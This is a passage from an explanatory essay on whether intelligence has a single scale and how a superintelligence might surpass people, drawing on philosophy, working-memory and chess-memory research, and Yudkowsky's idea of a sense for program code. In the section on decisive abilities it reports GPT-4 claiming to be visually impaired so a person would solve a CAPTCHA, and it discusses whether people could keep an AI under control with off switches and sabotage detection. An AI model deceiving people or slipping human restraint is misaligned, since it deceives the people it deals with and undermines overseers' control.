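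Other critics object to the concept of intelligence itself. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviewed the philosopher Tim Crane, who regards intelligence as an evaluative concept, like being moral or rational. People use it to judge how well someone does a cognitive task, and the standard varies with the context. For example, someone who is poor at mathematics may be very perceptive about other people. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, that no scale runs from a bacterium up to a philosopher, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence. In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) makes the more modest objection that nobody has ever established that intelligence comes in amounts. He thinks this objection doesn't depend on any definition of intelligence.

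### Comparing minds without a single number

These arguments make a good case that no single number measures intelligence, at least across very different kinds of mind. Even some defenders of IQ agree. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts the general factor as a measure of differences between people but considers it irrelevant to AI. He compared it to the overall score in a pentathlon in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published in 2022 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Better swimmers may also tend to be better fencers, but we learn nothing from this about how bodies work. Pinker added that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it would have existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could already beat people at recalling strings of digits and several other parts of the tests.

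Even if intelligence is many abilities, one mind could still be more intelligent than another by being better at all of them. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this argument in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly. His example is playing centre field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of them, and is therefore a better centre fielder however those skills are weighted.

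A reader of the blog objected that people understand the component skills of baseball much better than the components of intelligence. This makes it harder to show that one mind dominates another, but it doesn't make the claim meaningless. Kelly also can't easily reject comparisons within a single ability, because he makes one himself when he says that squirrels exceed people at one type of memory.

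Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a comparison of this kind too, granting that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". The choice of metric therefore hardly matters in that case. Likewise, when every plausible formula for intelligence ranks one mind above another, the order is not arbitrary, although the size of the gap still is. Their argument works against comparisons on which plausible formulas disagree, such as the one between a squirrel and a parrot.

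Crane's view also allows comparisons. Someone who makes every dish better than a neighbour does is the better cook, even though cooking well is an evaluative matter and nobody expects science to discover its hidden nature. Crane accepts that there is a real question about what people's cognitive capacities are. Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance in domains of interest, so one could restate his definition as a list of those capacities and drop the word "intelligence".

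Crane makes a separate argument in *The Myth of Artificial General Intelligence* that the nature of computation rules out human-level intelligence in computers, and he told Arnold that present AI systems have no minds. The philosopher David Chalmers avoids this dispute in *The Singularity* (2010) by judging machines only by what they produce. He points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious or truly intelligent.

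*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodies the claim that comparisons are meaningless by giving seven mock proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. One is that "human-level largeness" is undefined, because it could mean height, volume, weight or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. With infinitely many measures available, any machine will supposedly, and surely, be larger than people on some and smaller on others. Lamp posts already exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", according to a footnote. The mock proof fails because an ocean liner is larger than a person by any sensible measure.

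The joke depends partly on geometry, which links measures of size but not abilities. Doubling an object's height, width and depth multiplies its volume by eight, so much taller things are usually heavier. The parody shows that having many measures doesn't prevent a machine from exceeding people on all of them, but it gives no reason to expect that one will.

### Trade-offs and upper limits

Critics of a single scale need further premises to show that no machine will far exceed people in all abilities. Felten observes that superintelligence could exist even if all of Kelly's main claims were true, because a machine doesn't have to be unlimited or humanlike to outperform people. Kelly concedes at the end that he could be wrong and that the probability of a superhuman AI is greater than zero.

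Kelly's most important further premise is that every design involves trade-offs. A Swiss army knife does many jobs tolerably and none very well, and he expects the same of minds. Suppose two minds each have 20 units of some resource, such as energy, to divide between two abilities, and an ability's level is the number of units it receives. Because the total is fixed, a mind that surpasses the other in one ability must fall behind in the other. But a mind with 200 units could put 100 into each ability and surpass any 20-unit mind in both.

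Trade-offs of this kind prevent one mind from being better than another at everything only when the two have similar resources. Human brains have tight limits that machines don't share. Aaronson mentions the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and the supply of energy. A specialised machine might still beat a general one at any given task, as Kelly says, but both could be far better at it than people.

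Kelly also points out that after 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outdo people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that separate successes will add up to one all-round machine. But it matters less if machines can work together. In an interview with Eric Markowitz, Schneider predicted that superintelligence would come from savant-like systems linked into "megasystems".

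A group of specialists could exceed people at everything even if none of its members did. In the earlier example, one mind scored 9 and 3 on two abilities, and the other scored 4 and 7. A system that sent each task to the better mind would score 9 and 7, and so would dominate both. It would need to recognise which mind suits which task, and it would gain less on tasks that require both abilities at once.

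Pinker compares superintelligence to the powers of Superman. Anyone can imagine flight, great strength and X-ray vision in one body, but engineers have built machines that do each of these things using unrelated technologies, not a general "superpower". Aaronson replies that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same objection to a machine for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The general-purpose computer does all of these, so a collection of abilities that looks arbitrary can have a common basis. But programmers had to write separate software for each use, so the example doesn't show that a single improvement would raise every ability at once.

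Kelly also asks why people might not already be at or near the upper limit of intelligence. His own examples of calculators and search engines show that people are not at the limit of calculation or memory. There is less direct evidence about other abilities, but Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the highest level possible.

### The odds of dominance

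Felten's example shows that dominance is possible, but not how common it would be. If two minds' scores on *d* abilities are independent and come from the same distribution, a given mind is ahead on all of them with probability 2^(−*d*). This is about 1 in a thousand for ten abilities and 1 in a million for twenty. Nobody knows how many separate abilities there are, and dividing them more finely makes dominance rarer.

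The mind is much more likely to lead on every ability if the abilities are correlated. If they all correlate at 0.5 and follow the bell curve, the chance is 1/(*d* + 1), which is 1 in 11 for ten abilities and 1 in 101 for a hundred. This is because the mind's lead on each ability behaves like that ability's own random number minus one number shared by all the abilities, with all *d* + 1 numbers drawn independently from the same bell curve. The mind leads on everything only if the shared number is the smallest, and each number is equally likely to be the smallest.

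These figures are still for two minds drawn from the same distribution, which is a poor description of a person and an advanced machine. Suppose instead that the abilities are independent but the machine's average is higher on every one. The table shows how the machine's chance of dominating a randomly chosen person depends on its lead, measured in standard deviations.

| Machine's average lead on each ability | Chance with 10 abilities | Chance with 100 abilities |
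|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | Practically zero |
| 1 | 6% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 84% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 98% |

A large enough lead makes dominance likely even if the abilities are unrelated. Surpassing everyone takes a larger lead than surpassing a random person, since on a bell curve the best of eight billion people would be a little over six standard deviations above average.

The table also assumes that the machine has a lead in every ability. If its developers neglected one ability, or its design handles that ability badly, it could be well behind people there and would then almost never dominate them, however large its other leads. Bostrom's standard of "virtually all domains" is therefore easier to meet than strict dominance. Felten expects a long period in which machines are better at some things and people at others, with machines overtaking people in one ability after another.

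### Growth without a single scale

The computer scientist Ernest Davis has a narrower objection, about the speed of progress. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Davis (2014) complains that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single dimension and writes differential equations for it. Bostrom's basic equation sets the growth of intelligence equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite. Davis had anticipated that Bostrom would call the single dimension a simplification, but he objects that the expected rapid rise from human to superhuman intelligence depends on that simplification.

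He has a point, because the equation's predictions depend on the units. If a machine puts effort into improving itself in proportion to its intelligence, and the difficulty stays the same, its intelligence will double at regular intervals, say from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. The base-2 logarithm of intelligence ranks the machine's successive versions in the same order but rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3, which is steady growth rather than an explosion. Chalmers acknowledges that rescaling can make the argument fail. Predictions about specific abilities avoid the problem, because the date on which a machine can first do a particular job doesn't depend on the units.

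Davis also doubts that a machine of human ability could become superintelligent merely by running faster, because a machine running at a tenth of the speed could do all the same things given ten times as long. This is true, but speed often decides whether a result is useful. Davis's argument about Einstein is stronger. Bostrom expects the step from an average person to Einstein to be short for a machine, but Davis replies that scientists know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about the ones everybody shares.

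Chalmers restates the argument for an intelligence explosion without using intelligence at all. It requires a self-amplifying capacity *G*, meaning that more of *G* brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with *G*. It also requires a capacity *H* that people care about and that rises with *G*. In his example, *G* is programming ability and *H* is some specific ability to reason. The argument runs as follows:

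1. People create a system with δ times as much *G* as they have, where δ is greater than 1.
2. Because *G* is self-amplifying, that system can create one with at least δ times its own level of *G*, and so on. After *n* generations *G* is at least δⁿ times the human level.
3. Any given level of *H* has some level of *G* that guarantees it, so *H* eventually passes that level too.

If δ is 1.1, *G* passes 100 times the human level in the forty-ninth generation. Chalmers adds the condition that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, prevents the systems from using their abilities. The same reasoning applies to a list of abilities. If each ability has a level of *G* that guarantees surpassing people at it, a system above the highest of those levels surpasses people at every ability on the list. One could therefore reach dominance without measuring intelligence.

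The objection to a single scale doesn't affect this argument, but other objections do. Chalmers considers the possibility that a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only a 5 per cent gain in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. *G* would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Chalmers and Bostrom don't adequately support their assumptions about growth.

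The link between *G* and *H* could also fail, since a machine might become a much better programmer without becoming better at science, war or diplomacy. Chalmers calls the strength of such links an open question. Present AI models that are good at programming tend to be good at other things, but this doesn't show that improving their programming would improve everything else. Chalmers points out that *G* needs to rise only with the ability to create systems that have *H*, so a program with no talent for diplomacy might still be able to build one that has it. This makes the argument more plausible, but a designer that can't judge diplomacy may have trouble telling whether it has succeeded.

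### A lead in a few decisive abilities

A machine could be worse than people at some things and still become far more powerful than them. The AGI Friday newsletter article *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* accepts that chimpanzees may be smarter than people in very specific ways but argues that this no longer matters. People can irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and drive a car on the Moon, and chimpanzees survive because people let them.

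Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same comparison in *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, which accompanies their book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree with Davis that intelligence is not a simple scalar quantity and that gains in it may not always bring corresponding gains in power. But they reply that animals' abilities don't form a single scale either, and humans have still left chimpanzees far behind.

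Davis questions how much one can infer from humans about the power that intelligence brings. Brains grew much more before humans appeared than afterwards, and the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to people as people do to mice. Davis asks whether it might instead compare to people as an elephant does to a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but do not rule them.

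This suggests that people owe their power more to particular abilities than to a general increase in intelligence. When Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared children with apes, the children did about as well as chimpanzees on physical problems but were far better at learning from others. Learning from others lets each generation add to what earlier ones knew. If this explains much of human power, a lead in a few of the right abilities can be enough. But human power also took many people and many thousands of years to develop, so the lead didn't bring power by itself.

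For a machine, the decisive abilities might include programming, scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Whether a lead in these would be enough depends on how a weakness elsewhere affects the result. If a project requires ten abilities and fails when one is missing, the weakest ability sets the limit. But an agent can often get someone else to supply an ability it lacks. Schneider mentions a case in which GPT-4 claimed to be visually impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs.

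Some weaknesses are harder to make up for in this way. A machine that is bad at judging whom to trust can't safely rely on others to judge for it. One reader of AGI Friday expected AI systems to learn to avoid what they do badly, as people turn on the lights before entering a dark room. But the reader also expected a system attempting something very big to run into tasks it handles badly. The reader thought this would make events look stranger than most accounts suggest, but didn't think it would remove the danger to humanity.

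Any advantages people keep over the machine would protect them only if those advantages helped them restrain it. Being better at detecting sabotage might help, but being better at folding laundry would not do much. Power also depends on more than ability, including control of money, factories and electricity. Davis thinks people could keep control with an off switch that the machine can't reach, and Kelly adds that thinking cannot replace slow experiments. These are reasons to doubt that even a mind better than people at everything would automatically rule them, whether or not intelligence has one dimension.

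### Whether people will keep some advantages

Chilson and Schwitzgebel forecast that people will probably continue to outperform machines in some ways as long as the two have different cognitive architectures. Different architectures use different shortcuts, so they should fail at different tasks. This is a good reason to expect AI to have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses, but AI could still be better than people at everything. If people score 5 on each of three abilities and a machine scores 50, 8 and 300, the machine's abilities are very uneven, but it outperforms people on all three. Pocket calculators work nothing like brains, yet people have no advantage over them in multiplying large numbers.

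The forecast also leaves out machines that copy the human architecture. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its patterns of behaviour. A fast simulation of this kind should have human strengths as well as extra speed. Kelly replies that a mind running on very different material would not be equivalent in real time, and that very humanlike thought requires humanlike tissue. But his objection is largely about speed and cost, so better hardware could weaken it.

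As it stands, the forecast is almost impossible to refute, because someone can always invent a task that a particular machine fails at. A fair test would need a list of useful tasks fixed in advance, preferably by people who believe the forecast. The rules would have to specify how much time, money and outside help each side gets, and exclude tasks that only people can do by definition, such as producing a painting made by a human being.

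Repeated failure to find any such task would be strong evidence against the forecast. For example, an organisation could offer a large annual prize for a useful cognitive task at which trained people still beat the best machine, and nobody could claim it for several years. If machines quickly overtook people on each new test designed around human strengths, that would be weaker evidence against the forecast. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose rapidly, for example, but developers knew about the test and could work towards it, and a single test covers few of the things people do.

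Other evidence still favours Chilson and Schwitzgebel. AI systems fail at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, but this is weak evidence of a permanent gap because their success rate has risen several-fold since the test first appeared. Odd failures in areas where machines are already far ahead of people would be stronger evidence. In 2023 an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by exploiting a weakness that another program had found. The losing program could defeat any professional in ordinary play, but it still made mistakes that a person would have avoided. If such weaknesses keep turning up in much more capable systems, even after developers have tried to remove them, Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast will look considerably stronger.

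## How a mind could grasp larger structures than ours

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence: a mind that does what people do but much faster, a large group of minds working together, and a mind that thinks better. The third is the hardest to describe because nobody can point to an example. But experiments show roughly how complicated a structure can be before people fail to grasp it, which gives some idea of what a better mind might do differently.

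### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would have more than a year of thinking time in every hour. If a person took a minute to answer its question, the wait would feel like a week. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the physical reason for expecting large gains. Computer components are about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster.

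A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. It does best at jobs whose parts different members can do at the same time. Ten people looking for one fact on the internet will find it only a little sooner than one person would, but one person working ten times as fast will find it ten times sooner. Most large jobs include both steps that can be done at the same time and steps that must be done in order. If a tenth of the work must be done in order, ten workers can finish the job about five times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than ten times as fast.

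Readers of *Superintelligence 5* argued about whether science shows that collectives scale badly. One had counted important advances and reported that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists grew. This reader blamed poor organisation. Another, who had worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. The first graphene experiment, which won a Nobel Prize, needed little more than a flake and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment required stacking several flawless layers without short-circuiting them. The counts fit both explanations, so we can't conclude from them that adding minds is useless.

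*Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo and Leo, gives Bostrom's definition of the remaining form: a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explains "qualitatively" by comparing people with other animals. Yudkowsky (2002) observes in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that six people have a fair advantage over one, but one person has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

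Bostrom calls the tasks a mind can do as it stands its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes whatever it could do by first building another kind of mind. He thinks the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, since each could eventually create the others. A speed superintelligence, for example, could spend thousands of subjective years working out how to design a quality superintelligence.

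A mind could plausibly match another's abilities indirectly, by designing such a mind, only if it is already good enough at design. A chimpanzee that thought a million times faster would probably never design a human brain. Bostrom has to assume that human minds have passed whatever threshold the chimpanzee has not, and the history of technology gives some support for that. Even then, we can't infer from equal indirect reach how long the design work would take.

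### Talents that no human has

Bostrom's case for quality superintelligence starts from abilities that people have and other animals lack, such as complex language and long-term planning. He argues that neither speed nor group size can explain them. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have most of these abilities, while ants in huge societies and chimpanzees after intensive training do not. The difference must therefore lie partly in how the human brain is organised.

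People who are otherwise mentally normal can also lack particular talents. People with face blindness see and reason well but can't recognise their relatives by their faces. If a mind can lack one talent and keep the rest, the usual human set might lack some too. Bostrom suggests that there are possible talents no human has, and that a system with no more computing power than a human brain would gain enormously from having them.

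Yudkowsky gives an evolutionary reason to expect gaps of this kind. By his estimate, modern humans have existed for at most 100,000 years, which is long enough for evolution to adjust existing tendencies but hardly long enough to build a complex new faculty. Our ancestors' survival didn't depend on reading computer programs or judging statistics, so people do these things with faculties that evolved for other purposes.

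The argument makes it likely that unrealised talents exist. It gives much weaker evidence of how valuable they would be, since the only example of a huge gain is the one that separates people from apes. Further talents might bring smaller gains, or help with only a narrow range of problems. Going beyond the analogy requires identifying something that people do badly and explaining how a differently built mind could do it well.

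### The limits of working memory

Working memory holds what a person is keeping in mind at the moment, such as the digits to carry in a sum. The psychologist George Miller suggested in 1956 that people can remember about seven items in the short term. But they often manage this by combining items into chunks or repeating them silently. Cowan (2000), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed experiments that made these strategies difficult and concluded that the underlying limit averages about four chunks. Group averages ranged from three to five chunks, and individual limits from two to six.

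A chunk is a familiar pattern that memory handles as one item. Cowan defines it as a collection of concepts strongly associated with one another and much more weakly associated with the other chunks in use. His example is the string "fbicbsibmirs". Twelve unrelated letters would overload almost anyone, but an American who notices FBI, CBS, IBM and IRS has only four things to remember.

To measure the limit, researchers have to know what the chunks are. One method is to show a large array of items so briefly that people have no time to group them. Another is to make people repeat a single word aloud, which stops them from rehearsing the items. Researchers can also look for a sudden change in performance. For instance, people can quickly and accurately say how many dots are on a screen when there are up to about four, but they are slower and make more mistakes when there are more.

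In 2009 Zhijian Chen and Nelson Cowan tested whether memory is limited by the number of chunks. They taught people arbitrary pairs of words, such as "desk" and "ball", until each pair was familiar. When the participants had to keep saying "the" during a memory test, they remembered about three units, whether the units were single words or learned pairs, so they remembered about twice as many words with the pairs.

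Cowan sees no limit to the size of a chunk that comes from long-term memory, but a new chunk is limited to about four parts because a person has to hold them all in mind at once to connect them. A person can still come to know a symphony or a legal code, because those parts can themselves be chunks. If someone combines four items into one chunk, then four of those chunks into a larger one, the chunk will contain 1,024 items after five rounds.

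Psychologists still disagree about the number. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare Cowan's limit with a rival model that allows seven units, and treat how to measure capacity as an open question. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, argues that the limit applies less to the items than to the temporary links between them. He gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word. People made more errors on longer lists, but their wrong answers were usually other words from the same list rather than new ones. They still remembered the words but had lost track of which one belonged where. If Oberauer is right, the limit restricts the links a person needs to see how the parts of an unfamiliar structure fit together.

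### Memory for chess positions

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon studied how familiar patterns extend this small memory. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that chess masters consider no more moves than weaker players, but come up with better ones. He also found that masters can reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon tested a chess master, a strong amateur (a "class A" player) and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory on an empty board. Most positions came from real games between advanced players. The others had the same pieces scattered at random. The table shows how many pieces each player placed correctly at the first attempt.

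| Player | Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | Real end game (12–15 pieces) | Random middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3 |

In *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, Gobet and Simon (1996) estimated the figures for random positions from a graph. The master remembered four times as many pieces as the beginner in real middle games but had no advantage when the pieces were placed randomly. He must therefore have seen groups of pieces, or chunks, where the beginner saw single ones, rather than having a better memory in general. If a master remembers 20 pieces and has room for five chunks, each chunk must contain about four pieces.

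The researchers looked for these chunks in a second task, in which the players copied a position that remained in view. Players seldom paused for more than two seconds between pieces they placed after the same glance. Longer pauses therefore probably mark the boundaries between chunks in the memory task too.

The master knew a stock of smaller patterns that turn up in many games, and wasn't just remembering particular ones. In a further test with nine positions from a book of puzzles, he recognised four. He placed 83 per cent of the pieces correctly in those four and 79 per cent in the other five.

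With only three players, the study could easily have missed a small difference on random boards. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments that used such boards and found that the strongest group did better than the weakest in all but the 1973 study. The advantage is small, about one extra piece for every 400 points of chess rating, compared with about five in real positions. They attribute it to chance, since someone who knows a very large number of patterns will sometimes find one in a random arrangement.

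### How many interacting variables people can handle

Chunking helps when the parts of a problem form groups that a mind can treat as units. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues at the University of Queensland and Griffith University studied what happens when the parts don't form such groups. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on the values of others.

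For example, people may prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference may be stronger for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. That is a two-way interaction between freshness and flavour. If this difference in preference between the flavours is larger for cakes with icing, the interaction is three-way. To understand it, one has to consider freshness, flavour and icing together, because no two of them give the right answer.

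The participants were 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science who were used to reading such data. They looked at bar graphs of made-up results and completed a sentence to describe the interaction correctly. Each variable had two values, so a three-way interaction needed 8 bars and a five-way one needed 32. More bars meant more to read, which could by itself make a problem harder. Halford and colleagues therefore compared problems with the same number of bars, such as one three-way interaction and two separate two-way interactions.

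Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions people did no better than chance. They also became less confident. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes participants as saying "I kept losing information" and "I just lost track". Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables is about the most that people can process at once.

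The result applies to unfamiliar problems that people tried to solve in their heads. Someone who worked with five-way interactions every day might learn to recognise common types, and almost anyone could do better with an hour and a pencil and paper. The agreement with Cowan's four chunks may also be a coincidence, since remembering four items is a different task from working out how four variables affect one another. But the study is good evidence that people can't understand a new five-way interaction just by looking at it.

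A larger working memory would not remove this difficulty by itself. Four variables can form 11 groups of two or more, while twenty can form 1,048,555, and the variables in any of these groups might interact. A mind that held all twenty variables in view but examined the groups one by one would still be slow, so it would need some way of picking out the groups that matter.

### From reasoning to recognition

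People already have such a method in fields they know well. A beginner at chess notes where the bishop, knight and king stand, and works out that the knight can't move without exposing the king to attack. After many games, the player remembers the pattern together with what follows from it, so recognizing the pattern replaces several steps of reasoning. Chase and Simon describe the result as "fast, unconscious perceptual processing", and think it is no accident that masters say they "see" the right move.

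A mind can recognize many interacting parts as one pattern, without working through them in sequence. The best-studied example of this holistic cognition is face perception. In 1987 Andrew Young and colleagues joined the top half of one famous face to the bottom half of another and asked people to name the top half. People took longer when the two halves lined up than when they were offset, because the aligned halves looked like a new person. The effect disappeared when the faces were upside down. People evidently can't help seeing an upright face as a whole, even when attending to only half would make the task easier.

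The speed of recognition shows that the brain carries out a vast number of simple operations at once, rather than running through a long list of features. According to Yudkowsky, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so if recognising a face takes half a second, there is time for no more than about 100 steps one after another. People make little use of this parallel capacity when they reason deliberately. Yudkowsky writes that they "often solve general problems abstractly instead of perceptually", which is why they can discuss how vision works but could never see through deliberate thought.

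It isn't clear how far practice can teach people to see other things the way they see faces. Everyone practises on faces from birth, but evolution probably also prepared the brain for them. In 1986 Rhea Diamond and Susan Carey reported that dog experts had as much trouble with upside-down pictures of dogs as people have with upside-down faces, which suggested that the experts had learned to see dogs the way people see faces. Rachel Robbins and Elinor McKone repeated the test with other dog experts in 2007 and did not find the effect. Chess masters clearly learn to recognise patterns of several pieces, but that is far from taking in a whole position as effortlessly as a face.

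Recognition also fails when the material doesn't resemble past experience. The master in the 1973 study complained about positions that looked "unreasonable" and about positions taken from the middle of an exchange of pieces. A mind that relied on recognition alone would be fast and often right, but it would need slower methods for anything unlike what it had seen before.

### A pattern in five coins

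Suppose someone tosses five fair coins and a light comes on whenever an odd number of them show heads. The light comes on for 16 of the 32 ways the coins can fall, so its chance of being on is one half. That chance stays the same after seeing any four of the coins, however they fall, so predicting the light better than by guessing requires seeing all five. For example, if exactly three of the four show heads, the light will be on if the fifth coin shows tails and off if it shows heads, and both are equally likely.

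Yet the rule is easy to state, and anyone can check it by counting heads. A rule that used the wrong coins would match the light only half the time, so its chance of matching it on 20 tosses in a row is about one in a million.

Halford's participants got lost with five interacting variables, but people can easily tell whether the number of heads among five coins is odd or even, though the answer depends on all five coins together. They can take the coins one at a time and remember only whether the count so far is odd or even. Most rules for five coins have no such summary, just as most ways of sorting the answers to ten yes-or-no questions have no pattern. The number of parts therefore matters less than whether a simple idea connects them.

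Finding the rule is much harder than checking it. Suppose that there are 100 coins and nobody knows which five control the light.

| Coins in the group | Possible groups among 100 coins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 |
| 3 | 161,700 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 |
| 10 | About 17 trillion |

A person who checked one group of five every minute, without sleeping, would need up to 143 years. A computer that checked a million a second would need 75 seconds, or about 200 days if ten coins controlled the light. The person is limited by checking speed rather than lack of data, because after 40 tosses the chance that any wrong group of five still fits is less than one in 10,000.

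The search is hard because a wrong group looks like pure chance even if it contains four of the right coins. If the light instead came on when most of the five coins showed heads, each of the five would match the light 69 per cent of the time, so an observer could find them one by one without considering any groups. Nobody knows how many patterns in nature are as well hidden as the odd-number rule. Most of the patterns people have found must have left some trace in their parts, but that could be because people seldom find those that leave none.

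Someone who suspects an odd-or-even rule can find the five coins without checking millions of groups. Each toss gives an equation about which coins count, and slightly more than 100 tosses are usually enough to solve for all of them with school algebra, using only the values odd and even. This simple algebra stops working if the light sometimes comes on at random.

Seeing all 100 coins at once would not be enough by itself. Recognition tolerates small differences, which is why a face remains recognisable with a new haircut, but turning over one of the five coins always reverses the light. A better mind would need to combine wider perception for patterns that tolerate small changes, faster search for patterns that don't, and better ideas about what to search for.

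### A sense for program code

The most detailed example of an unrealised talent is Yudkowsky's proposal to give an AI a sensory modality for program code, which would do for programs what the visual system does for light. The visual system picks out edges and combines them into surfaces, shapes and then objects before a person starts to reason about what to do with them.

In *What is a codic cortex?*, Yudkowsky (2000) contrasts this with how people read a program that plays noughts and crosses. A programmer goes through it line by line, works out what each part does and infers that the whole will play the game. Unless the program is very small, the programmer soon loses track of the actual code and reasons from memory about what it's supposed to do, and so can miss bugs where the two differ. An AI with the new modality would perceive all the code and its larger features at once, up to the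 limits of its working memory.

He sketched how it might work:

1. The system runs each line of a program on perhaps a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones, to form a picture of what the line does.
2. It picks out simple features, such as a place where the program uses a memory address without checking that the address is valid.
3. It combines these into larger features, such as a loop or a search, and eventually into qualities such as how neatly the program divides into independent parts.
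4. The rest of the mind forms concepts from these perceptions and uses them to design new programs.

The modality itself would only perceive code, not write it. Yudkowsky's test in the 2002 paper is whether it could perceive two differently written programs as the same procedure, as people recognise a chair from the front and from the side. For example, one program might calculate a series of numbers with a loop and another by calling itself, and the two might have no lines in common.

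He denied that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had such a sense for chess, because it examined huge numbers of positions without noticing features that recurred among them. Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat in 1997, had no special chess sense either, but had formed powerful concepts using his ordinary vision. A mind with a real chess sense would combine Deep Blue's search with Kasparov's ability to form concepts, and would perceive regularities in the whole tree of possible moves.

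Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* quotes Yudkowsky's comparison of a human programmer to a blind painter and disputes it. People have already become far better at programming by inventing languages in which a few lines replace a box of punched cards. The article grants that machines are better at detailed bookkeeping, but says the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject. For example, a designer of accounting software has to understand accounts, which no sense for code would teach them.

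Perception also discards detail, which is why optical illusions occur. A system that recognised the general shape of a program might miss one wrong symbol, which can be enough to make a program for finding prime numbers only seem to work. It is also mathematically impossible for any procedure to determine what every possible program will do. The modality would therefore have to work alongside exact checking. Human programmers can already prove that a program is correct, but they rarely do because the work is so slow. A mind that perceived the relevant structure directly might find it routine.

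Nobody built the modality as Yudkowsky described it. Language models learned to program from enormous amounts of existing code, and they take in thousands of lines at a time. They write software well but fail at much other professional work, which fits his prediction that an AI could beat people at programming before it matched them generally. Their skill doesn't show that they perceive code in his sense, since learning from so many human examples could produce it without such perception.

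### What "too large" can mean

A structure can be too large for people to grasp because it has too many interacting parts, changes too slowly, or covers too wide an area, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

Continents drift a few centimetres a year, too slowly for a person to notice in a lifetime, but an animation that compresses 100 million years into a minute makes the movement obvious. A satellite picture shows the spiral of a hurricane hundreds of kilometres across, while someone inside it experiences only wind and rain. In both cases, a tool changes the scale so that people can see the structure. A mind that could perceive long periods or wide areas directly would gain mainly by noticing patterns that nobody had thought to film or map.

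Greater speed makes slow changes harder to perceive directly. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, a day would feel like 27 years, and the continents would seem even more fixed than they do to us. A long and accurate memory would help by letting the mind compare records made far apart in time.

Having too many parts is a more serious problem, because reducing the scale removes what one is looking for. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion groups of three. A biologist can summarise them by averaging the activity of related genes, but an average may hide the interaction that matters. In the coin example, someone told that 52 of the 100 coins show heads learns almost nothing about the light.

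Some structures, such as the climate, are too large in all three ways. Oceans, ice, air and living things affect one another across the whole planet, in some cases over thousands of years. People study the climate by dividing it into parts and using computers to combine them. How well notes, time and such tools make up for a small working memory depends partly on what it takes to understand something. Existing machines have already found some hidden patterns that people had overlooked.

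### Better equipment for the same kind of mind

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to a new kind of intelligence. On this view, faster processing, a larger memory and direct sharing of knowledge between copies are only better equipment. A superintelligence would use them to do the same things as a human mind, just as a large telescope obeys the same optics as a small one.

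A person with a pencil and unlimited paper could, in principle, follow any computer program, which gives the objection some support. But a person doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do the 10¹⁵ operations that a modern graphics chip can perform in a few seconds.

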